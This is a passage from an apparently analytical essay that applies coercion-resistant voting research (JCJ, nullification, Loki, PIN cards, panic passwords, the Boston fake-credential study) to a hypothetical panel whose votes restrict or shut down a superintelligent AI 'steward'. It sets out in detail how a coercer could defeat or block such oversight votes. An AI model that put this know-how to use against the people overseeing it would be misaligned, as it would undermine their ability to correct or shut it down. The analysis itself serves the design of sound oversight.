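5. Anyone who knows the opposite key can now cancel a vote. To cancel a yes vote, they need the matching "no" key.
6. The authority subtracts the cancelled votes and announces the final count.

The person cancelling a vote must not reveal which one it is. To cancel the third of four yes votes, for example, they submit the encrypted flags 0, 0, 1, 0. A zero-knowledge proof shows that each flag is either a 0, or a 1 from someone who knows the matching "no" key. The authority combines everybody's flags while they are still encrypted, so cancelling the same vote twice has no further effect. It then decrypts only the total. Anyone can submit a list of zeros to help hide who is cancelling votes.

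The voter can do this herself or ask people she trusts, whom Chaum and colleagues call hedgehogs. This avoids the main weakness of revoting. Suppose Ines has given her "no" key to her sister abroad, with instructions to cancel any approval that would loosen control of the steward. The man can take Ines's keys, cast the fourth approval and try to hold her until the command takes effect, but her sister can cancel the approval while he is holding her. To prevent that, he would have to find out that the sister was involved and then reach her too.

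But the total shows that somebody cancelled one approval. If the other three came from his accomplices, he knows it was the one he cast for Ines. He can't prove whether Ines or a helper cancelled it, but he may not care.

The man can also use her keys to cancel her sincere approvals. If he copies the keys of four of the seven correctors, he can block every command, including one to restrict a steward that has gone wrong. Four fake credentials would not let him do this. Chaum and colleagues acknowledge that either side can cancel and that the voter cannot then cast a new vote. They argue that a strong enough coercer can stop someone from voting in any system.

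They also describe a variant in which each cancellation flips the vote, so an odd number of cancellations reverses it and an even number leaves it unchanged. They recommend plain cancellation. A panel should avoid flipping, since a thief could use it to turn "no change" into an approval.

Nullification covers a case that fake credentials don't, in which someone secretly copies Ines's real credential from her device and she never gets the chance to hand over a fake. Chaum, Carback and Clark (2026) argue in *Revisiting Silent Coercion* that she can no longer be sure of casting the vote she intends, but can still nullify. VoteXX's designers say that other voting systems can add nullification as an extra layer. A panel could add it to fake credentials, but only for commands that loosen control, because cancelling an approval of such a command leaves the existing rules in place.

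### Using past ballots as a signal

*Thwarting Last-Minute Voter Coercion*, by Giustolisi, Sheikhi Garjan and Schuermann, presents Loki, a voting system that is meant to protect a voter even when the coercer acts last. The voter's secret is her own voting history rather than a credential she has to hide.

Each voter has a public list of encrypted ballots under her name. A voting server regularly adds noise ballots, which are re-encrypted copies of her last valid ballot. Only she and the server know which ballots she cast. Whenever she votes, she includes an encrypted list of the ballots she has cast freely. If this list is correct, the server accepts the new ballot and adds a copy of it. Otherwise, it treats the ballot as coerced and adds a copy of the last valid one instead. The last ballot on the public list counts.

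Suppose Ines approves a restriction on the steward while she is alone. The man turns up just before the window closes, and she tells him she hasn't voted yet.

| Position | Added by | Choice | Claimed history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registrar | Empty starting ballot | |
| 2 | Ines | Restrict the steward | No earlier ballots (correct) |
| 3 | Server | Copy of ballot 2 | |
| 4 | The man | No change | No earlier ballots (wrong) |
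| 5 | Server | Copy of ballot 3 | |

Ballot 5 counts, so the restriction gets her approval. The man sees five encrypted ballots and can't tell what the last one contains. Zero-knowledge proofs show that the server copied one of the two ballots it was allowed to copy, without showing which.

Loki stores each history as a binary number, with a 1 for each of the voter's free ballots and a 0 for every other ballot. After ballot 3, Ines's history is 010, or 2. Adding a noise ballot makes it 0100, or 4, while adding a free ballot instead would make it 0101, or 5. The server can update the number without decrypting it, because squaring both parts of a suitable El Gamal pair doubles the number it encrypts.

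A coercer could submit many ballots, each with a different guess at the history. Giustolisi and colleagues calculate that the number of guesses he needs grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a list of 20 ballots, he would need up to 10,946 guesses to be sure of success.

### Guessing the history

That calculation treats every possible history as worth trying, but most people vote only once. Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias use this fact in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*. If a list contains *m* ballots and the voter cast at most one of them freely, there are only *m* + 1 possible histories, or 21 for a list of 20 ballots.

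They tested the attack on figures from Estonia's 2021 local elections. Of the five recent elections they considered, this one had the most repeat voting, which made it the hardest case for the attacker. Even so, 95.47 per cent of online voters cast only one online vote.

Loki's designers recommend that the server imitate voters' habits when it adds noise, so it would usually add one noise ballot per person. Leaving aside the copy that follows every ballot, at least 84.36 per cent of people would have no more than two ballots on their lists. For them, the coercer needs at most three guesses about which ballot the voter cast freely: neither, the first or the second. He puts his own choice in a ballot for each guess, so he doesn't need to know which guess was right.

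The analysis divides the voting period into short steps and allows one ballot per voter in each. The coercer's chance of success depends on how many steps remain:

| Steps left | Chance that the coercer's choice counts |
|---|---|
| Three or more | At least 80.53% |
| Two | At least 53.69% |
| One | At least 26.84% |

The first figure is 84.36 per cent of 95.47 per cent, and the other two are two-thirds and one-third of the first. All three are probably too low, because one step of the calculation uses the 45.21 per cent who abstained when it should use the 54.79 per cent who voted. Correcting this raises them to about 89, 59 and 30 per cent.

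More noise would slow the attack but not prevent it. If the server added a ballot at every step, a coercer who started before the halfway point could still try every one-vote history and would succeed at least 95 per cent of the time. If he started after 80 of 100 steps, he would have time for only 20 of 81 guesses and would succeed about 24 per cent of the time.

A correct guess also locks the voter out, even if the coercer then leaves her alone for the rest of the voting period. The server adds his ballot to its record of her free ballots, but she doesn't know which of his attempts it accepted. Her own record no longer matches the server's, so the server rejects her next genuine ballot as coerced. To recover, she would have to guess his history, and he can make that harder by submitting more ballots.

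Someone who hasn't voted is exposed too, because the coercer's most obvious guess, that her history is empty, is correct. She may have to vote just to undo what he did in her name. For example, a corrector who was content to leave the steward alone might find that the coercer had approved its shutdown in her name.

Loki's designers published a security proof, but Qiao and colleagues found that its definition treats every ballot from the coercer as invalid from the start. The proof therefore does not address whether he could guess the history. Qiao and colleagues instead use the definition by Küsters and colleagues, which also requires that the voter's own choice be counted.

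### What a short list reveals

In the second attack, the coercer orders a voter not to vote, then counts the ballots on her list after the election to check whether she obeyed. Loki's server adds at least one noise ballot for every voter. So if the coercer finds only one ballot, apart from its automatic copy, he can conclude that the server added it and that she obeyed.

With the Estonian figures, an obedient voter would have only one ballot on her list about 95 per cent of the time. A voter who disobeyed would almost always have at least two, her own and the server's. The man could therefore detect most disobedience without decrypting anything.

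The JCJ-style credentials in CR-Loki, Qiao and colleagues' repaired version, stop the guessing attack but not this one. To hide who stayed silent, the server also adds a ballot at every step in which the voter doesn't add one. The extra ballots would require little computation for a small panel. With one-minute steps, seven correctors would need 20,160 re-encryptions in a 24-hour window. The bigger drawback is still that the panel must trust the server.

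### Why some secret has to come first

Qiao and colleagues then ask whether a cleverer signal could save Loki's original aim. They want a system with two features: the voter's only free moment may come at any time during voting, and she shares no secret with the authorities beforehand. They prove that no system can have both and still resist coercion if it meets five conditions:

- Every ballot carries a signal that the server uses to decide whether the voter cast it freely.
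- The last ballot that the server accepts from each voter counts.
- The server always accepts an honest voter's first signal.
- Properly made ballots pass the public check of the count.
- The server judges each voter's signals from her own records, without using anyone else's.

The voter must also have a realistic chance of voting in each of the first two steps. Qiao and colleagues believe every known coercion-resistant design meets the five conditions. JCJ avoids the result because its credentials are secrets agreed in advance, and VoteAgain avoids it by requiring free time after the coercion.

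The proof turns on what the server does with a second ballot. If there is no prior secret, a coercer who has taken Ines's signing key can produce the same first signal as she can. Suppose that two ballots arrive in her name, one from her and one from him, each made as if it were her first. The server always accepts the earlier one, so there are two possibilities for the later one:

1. **The server accepts it.** The man lets Ines vote first, then submits his own ballot. It replaces hers.
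2. **The server rejects it.** The man votes first. When Ines gets her free moment, the server rejects her ballot.

If the server decides at random, one of these outcomes must still occur at least half the time. The man knows how the system works, so he can choose the order that suits him. Formally, the theorem is that his chance of success is not negligible, meaning that longer keys can't make it vanish. The argument fails if there is a secret agreed in advance, because he can no longer produce Ines's first signal.

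### A steward that watches for duress

A superintelligent steward might try to recognise, without fake credentials, when a corrector was acting under threat. The theorem covers the case where the steward acts as the voting server and looks only at the commands it receives, perhaps at their timing or at how often the corrector has changed her mind. If it shares no secret with Ines and the other conditions hold, the man can imitate whatever pattern marks a free command. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the proof doesn't limit how cleverly the server may judge the signals.

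The theorem assumes that the man can reproduce everything Ines could send. That may not hold if the steward studies Ines herself, because it might hear strain in her voice, see a stranger in her kitchen or notice that she has missed her usual train. If the steward has known her for years, it may also know habits that the man doesn't, and these would work like a shared secret even though nobody had agreed on one. The steward might also compare her with the other correctors, which the fifth condition excludes.

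By analogy with the theorem, a watchful steward would face a similar dilemma, though the theorem does not prove that it must fail. If it trusted the latest calm message, the man could wait until Ines had acted, then make her deliver a rehearsed, calm reversal or fake one with her voice. If it distrusted sudden reversals, he could act first, and her genuine correction would look suspicious. How often this worked would depend on how well he could imitate her, which the theorem does not quantify. It would be risky to assume that he would do it badly, since Loki's designers expected people's behaviour to be harder to guess than it was.

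The steward's mistakes would be harmful even if nobody tried to fool it. Suppose one approval in a hundred is coerced, and the steward flags 90 per cent of coerced approvals but also 5 per cent of genuine ones. Out of 10,000 approvals, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495. About 85 per cent of the approvals it ignored would be genuine, and some might be for its own shutdown.

Also, the theorem concerns getting Ines's own choice counted, which is harder than stopping the man's approval. To stop the approval, the steward could ignore both commands if two conflicting ones arrived in her name, which would need no secret. But the man could use this rule, as he could nullification, to block any restriction she supported.

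Ines and the steward could instead agree in advance on a secret sign, such as a word she includes only when she is not being coerced. The impossibility result would no longer apply, but this would still be a fake-credential scheme, with the word as the credential, any other word as a fake, and the steward as the checker.

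## Would people under threat use a fake credential correctly?

A fake credential protects people under threat only if they can remember the real one, tell it apart from the fakes, and lie about it to someone who may harm their family. Security proofs assume that people can do all three, but there is little evidence about whether they can.

### The Boston study

*E-Vote Your Conscience* reports the best evidence, from an experiment in Boston. Over three months, researchers recruited 150 people in a suburban park and paid them $20 each for about half an hour. Participants were 19 to 83 years old, and all said they had registered to vote before. Each watched a short video, made credentials at a TRIP kiosk, and used a phone to vote in a mock election on a harmless question, such as their favourite colour.

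Thirty people were in a control group that wasn't told about fake credentials. The other 120 learned about them as "test credentials", a name the researchers chose because "fake" might sound bad. Of these 120, 96 per cent understood what the fakes were for, and 53 per cent said they would make one in a real election. Among the rest, 39 people saw no need for a fake, and 11 found the idea cumbersome or confusing.

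In the study, 92 people chose to make a fake credential. The researchers then asked them to vote with their real one, and nine failed, which gives the paper's error rate of 10 per cent. One of the nine had misread a screen and thrown the real credential away. The other eight had marked their credentials differently, so they should have been able to tell them apart. They may have forgotten which was which, misread the instructions or lost concentration. A few participants hid their credentials under the table, so some of the eight may have seen the researcher as a possible coercer and used a fake on purpose. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 18 per cent.

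People made mistakes despite knowing the rule. In a quiz at the kiosk, 91 of the 92 people correctly answered on their first attempt that only they could tell their credentials apart, by the pen marks they had made.

The marks people put on their credentials can show a coercer which one is real. Of the 88 people whose credentials the researchers examined, 37 had marked them so that nobody else could tell which was real, but 32 had labeled them explicitly, mostly with words such as "Real" and "Test". If Ines did that, a man who searched her desk would know which one to take. She could swap the labels to mislead him, but she would have to remember the swap.

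### What the participants did not face

Nobody threatened the participants, and they used their credentials minutes after making them. A corrector might have to keep hers for years. TRIP's users need to remember their pen marks only until they load the real credential onto a device, but after that they must remember which device, account or PIN protects it. The researchers did not test whether users could remember this. In the earlier password studies they cite, between 23 and 98 per cent of people remembered their passwords, a range too wide to predict how a corrector would do.

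The participants were also members of the public with a few minutes' instruction. Correctors could train for days and rehearse every few months, so they might make far fewer mistakes. The security training helped participants notice a dishonest kiosk, which gives some reason to expect this, but more than half of those who had the training still failed to report the problem to the researcher.

Fear could cancel out the benefit of training. Emergency PINs for cash machines might have shown how people perform under threat, but no bank ever used them, so there is no experience from real robberies to draw on. Police Magazine reports the banking industry's argument that victims could be in more danger while they struggled to remember an emergency PIN. The inventor of one such system replied that the technology shouldn't be rejected just because it can't save every victim.

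His invention shows how exceptions can complicate a simple rule. PINs such as 2222 and 4334 are the same when typed backwards, so the Federal Trade Commission describes a separate solution for them, in which 2222 becomes 3333 and 4334 becomes 3443. A frightened customer would have to remember which rule applied to her PIN. JCJ's rule has no such exceptions, because any value other than the real credential is a fake.

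The study also measured only mistakes in which people used a fake credential instead of the real one. Ines could panic and make the opposite mistake, giving the man her real credential. Nobody knows how often that would happen.

### What a mistake costs the panel

Because the checkers silently drop invalid approvals, Ines may believe she has voted for a shutdown when she has used the wrong credential.

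The table shows how often a command would still reach a quorum of four, assuming that each approving corrector has the same chance of using the wrong credential and errs independently of the others. The three error rates are the Boston figure and the two ends of its plausible range.

| Correctors who approve | 5% error rate | 10% error rate | 18% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 81% | 66% | 45% |
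| Five | 98% | 92% | 78% |
| Six | 99.8% | 98% | 92% |
| Seven | 99.98% | 99.7% | 98% |

Such mistakes would rarely stop a command that everyone supports, but at the Boston rate a command with exactly four supporters would fail about a third of the time. Training that cut the error rate to 1 per cent would raise that command's chance of success from 66 to 96 per cent. These figures are correct only if people make mistakes independently, and a confusing software update could mislead all four supporters on the same day.

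Lowering the quorum to three would also help, since four supporters would then succeed 95 per cent of the time. But a coercer would need only three approvals to force a command through.

A corrector who is unsure which credential is real could instead approve the command with every credential she holds. Only the real one would count, and the others would look like dummy commands. If she has already given one to the man, she must leave it out, because he would see from JCJ's public search for duplicates that somebody else was using it. The extra entries also make her slightly easier to detect. If she has three fakes and has given him one, her evasion adds three invalid entries to the record instead of one. If a checker adds between 0 and 99 dummies, the man's advantage from counting invalid entries then rises from 0.01 to 0.03, which seems acceptable for a vote on shutting down a dangerous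 steward.

This doesn't help with the opposite mistake, which is giving the real credential under threat. Suppose three correctors sincerely want to loosen control of the steward, and the man threatens the other four. If each of the four has a 10 per cent chance of giving him her real credential, he gets the approval he needs 34 per cent of the time.

### A card and a PIN

Neumann and Volkamer (2012), in *Civitas and the Real World*, concluded that handling credentials was the most serious usability problem in Civitas. They proposed storing the credential on an electronic identity card. At registration, the voter chooses a PIN where no coercer can see her. Later she types it into a card reader with its own keys and screen. The correct PIN produces a ballot with her real credential, while any other PIN produces one with a fake. Ines would only have to remember a few digits, and under threat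 she could make up different ones.

The card does this by storing the credential divided by the PIN. In the small-number system used earlier, suppose Ines's credential is 16 and her PIN is 3. The card stores 13, because 13 × 3 = 39, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. If she tells the man that her PIN is 4, the card computes 13 × 4 = 52, which leaves a remainder of 6, so it produces a fake credential.

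In *Revisiting Practical and Usable Coercion-Resistant Remote E-Voting*, Estaji, Haines and colleagues found several weaknesses in later versions of this design. A full-length credential is practically impossible to guess, but a PIN has to be short enough to remember. Someone with the card could prepare a ballot for every possible PIN in about 22 hours, even with 2014 technology. The man could therefore take Ines's card and cast a valid approval within a 24-hour decision window, whatever she told him. If the card had to wait a minute between ballots, trying 10,000 PINs would take about a week. But he could also learn from the delay that she had just used the card, or keep the card busy so that she couldn't vote.

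Guessing also makes the public search for duplicates dangerous. If the man tries the correct PIN and Ines has voted separately, the search shows that the two ballots contain the same credential. He then knows her PIN and that she has disobeyed him. He could also keep the card to stop her from voting. If correctors had several cards each, he could demand them all. Estaji and colleagues therefore propose combining the PIN with a long key that the voter can store on any device and copy to several places.

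A mistyped PIN causes the same silent failure as a mistyped credential. *E-Vote Your Conscience* cites an earlier study by Neto and colleagues in which 80 students and other people connected with universities tried three ways of getting a credential. Everyone succeeded with two of them, but only 85 per cent succeeded with the third, which required them to set a password in person.

Estaji and colleagues suggest accepting a few likely mistakes. If the PIN is 1234, the system might also accept 2134, with two digits swapped, and 1235, with one digit wrong. The checkers can test an entered PIN *x* with the formula (*x* − 1234)(*x* − 2134)(*x* − 1235), which equals zero only if *x* is one of the three accepted PINs. They calculate this on encrypted values, because anyone who could read the formula could work out the PIN.

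This tolerance could be disastrous for a corrector under threat. If Ines panics and changes only the last digit of her real PIN, the system may treat the fake PIN as a typing mistake and count the approval the man is forcing her to give. Tolerance also makes guessing easier. If the system accepted PINs with any one digit wrong or any two neighbouring digits swapped, up to 40 of the 10,000 four-digit PINs would work, so a random guess could succeed as often as one time in 250.

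### Words instead of numbers

Clark and Hengartner looked for a password system that catches typing mistakes without exposing the user's lie. They wanted many panic passwords, with many invalid passwords close to them, so that a typo would usually produce a visible error. The system also had to be easy to use under duress.

Clark and Hengartner proposed a password of five dictionary words. Any other five dictionary words signal panic, and anything else gets an error message. A dictionary of 25,000 words allows about 10²² combinations. If Ines's credential included the word "gravel" and she typed "gravvel", her device would prompt her to try again. The message wouldn't help the man, because he could already see that "gravvel" isn't in the dictionary. The device wouldn't detect the mistake if she typed "gavel", which is also a dictionary word, or if she confused a fake set of words with the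 real one. Clark and Hengartner had no data on how many errors the system would detect and called for user studies.

A corrector's device could use such words to represent her credential, but she should prepare her fake in advance. If the registrar picked the real words at random, five words she made up while frightened might look suspicious, because she might choose objects in the room or words connected with her son.

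Clark and Hengartner also describe a system, used by some US government agencies, that combines a password with a PIN. Entering the correct password with a wrong PIN signals panic. The victim has to reveal the correct password to send this signal, so the attacker then needs to guess only the PIN. Surrendering a smart card creates the same problem.

### A coercer who knows about fakes

The man has probably read about fake credentials too. If he makes Ines write down every credential she has, she can leave out the real one. But if she keeps her credentials on paper, he can search the house and use everything he finds.

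The reviewers of the Boston study said a coercer might strip-search a voter as soon as she leaves the registration booth. Ines would be safer if she kept only fakes at home and hid her real credential elsewhere, but it would then be harder to reach in an emergency, and she would need to visit the hiding place without being followed.

The coercer may also live with her. In the Boston study, 26 per cent of participants said they or someone they knew had experienced pressure over a vote or an attempt to buy it, and family members were the most common source. A husband could search the house for months and notice unexplained trips.

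He could also hold Ines until he saw the steward do what he wanted. Her fake would keep his approval from counting, but she couldn't use her real credential while he held her. When the command failed, he would probably accuse her of lying. The fake would give her colleagues up to a day to notice she was missing, but it wouldn't free her.

The coercer might also never believe Ines, because she can't prove that a credential is real even when it is. If he wants certainty, he has no obvious point at which to stop. She could then face as much violence for obeying as for lying, which gives her less reason to obey. But a frightened parent may give up the real credential anyway, hoping to end the threat.

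*Caveat Coercitor*, by Grewal, Ryan and colleagues, lists the need to pass off fake credentials as real among the usability problems of systems like JCJ. In its alternative, a threatened voter can hand over her real credential without lying and then vote as she wishes. If the same credential is used to vote for two different candidates, neither vote counts. The authorities publish how many credentials had conflicting votes, and can reject the result if the cancelled votes could have changed it.

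This would also warn the panel if somebody secretly copied a credential and used it to contradict its owner. But on a panel of seven it has the same drawbacks as nullification, because a published conflict could expose Ines and the man could use her credential to cancel her sincere approvals.

### Is there any point in threatening her?

The economist Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that the secret ballot protects voters from intimidation because they cannot prove how they voted. A voter and anyone who might threaten him both know that "any punishment would be unrelated to the way he actually voted". By the same reasoning, if Ines's son is in equal danger whether she gives the man a real credential or a fake, she gains nothing by giving him the real one. If the man understands this, he gains nothing by threatening her.

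Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) also explained how to get round the problem. If nobody can observe whether a person has kept a bargain, the other side can tie the reward or punishment to something visible. A vote-buyer can pay if his candidate wins, and an employer can punish all the staff for what one of them did. The man could tell Ines that her son will come home when the steward stops watching the grid.

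In a national election this is a weak threat, because one vote almost never changes the result. It is much stronger on the panel of seven, where Ines's approval may well decide the outcome. In the earlier example, where the man already controlled three of the other members, obeying would reduce the chance of punishment by 86 percentage points. Schelling's argument for the secret ballot is therefore much weaker for a small panel than for an electorate.

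The argument also holds only if the coercer understands the system before he acts. Schelling points out that appearing obstinate helps before somebody makes a threat but does little good afterwards. The panel should therefore publicise its use of fake credentials, even though this makes coercers more suspicious of whatever they receive. Ines has to believe in the system too. Grewal and colleagues similarly assume in their design that empty threats won't dissuade a voter from casting her ballot.

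Some of Schelling's other examples describe firmer protection, such as trucks with signs saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and locks. Threatening the driver is useless because he can't obey. Ines can, so a man who thinks she is lying may believe that more pressure will work.

A panel could come closer to the truck's arrangement by keeping the real credentials in guarded rooms that each corrector has to enter alone. Ines could not then hand over her real credential at home or use it in front of the man. He could still order her to go in and approve his command, but she would be out of his sight inside and could choose "no change". But the rooms would slow an emergency shutdown, and he could stop her from approving one by keeping her away.
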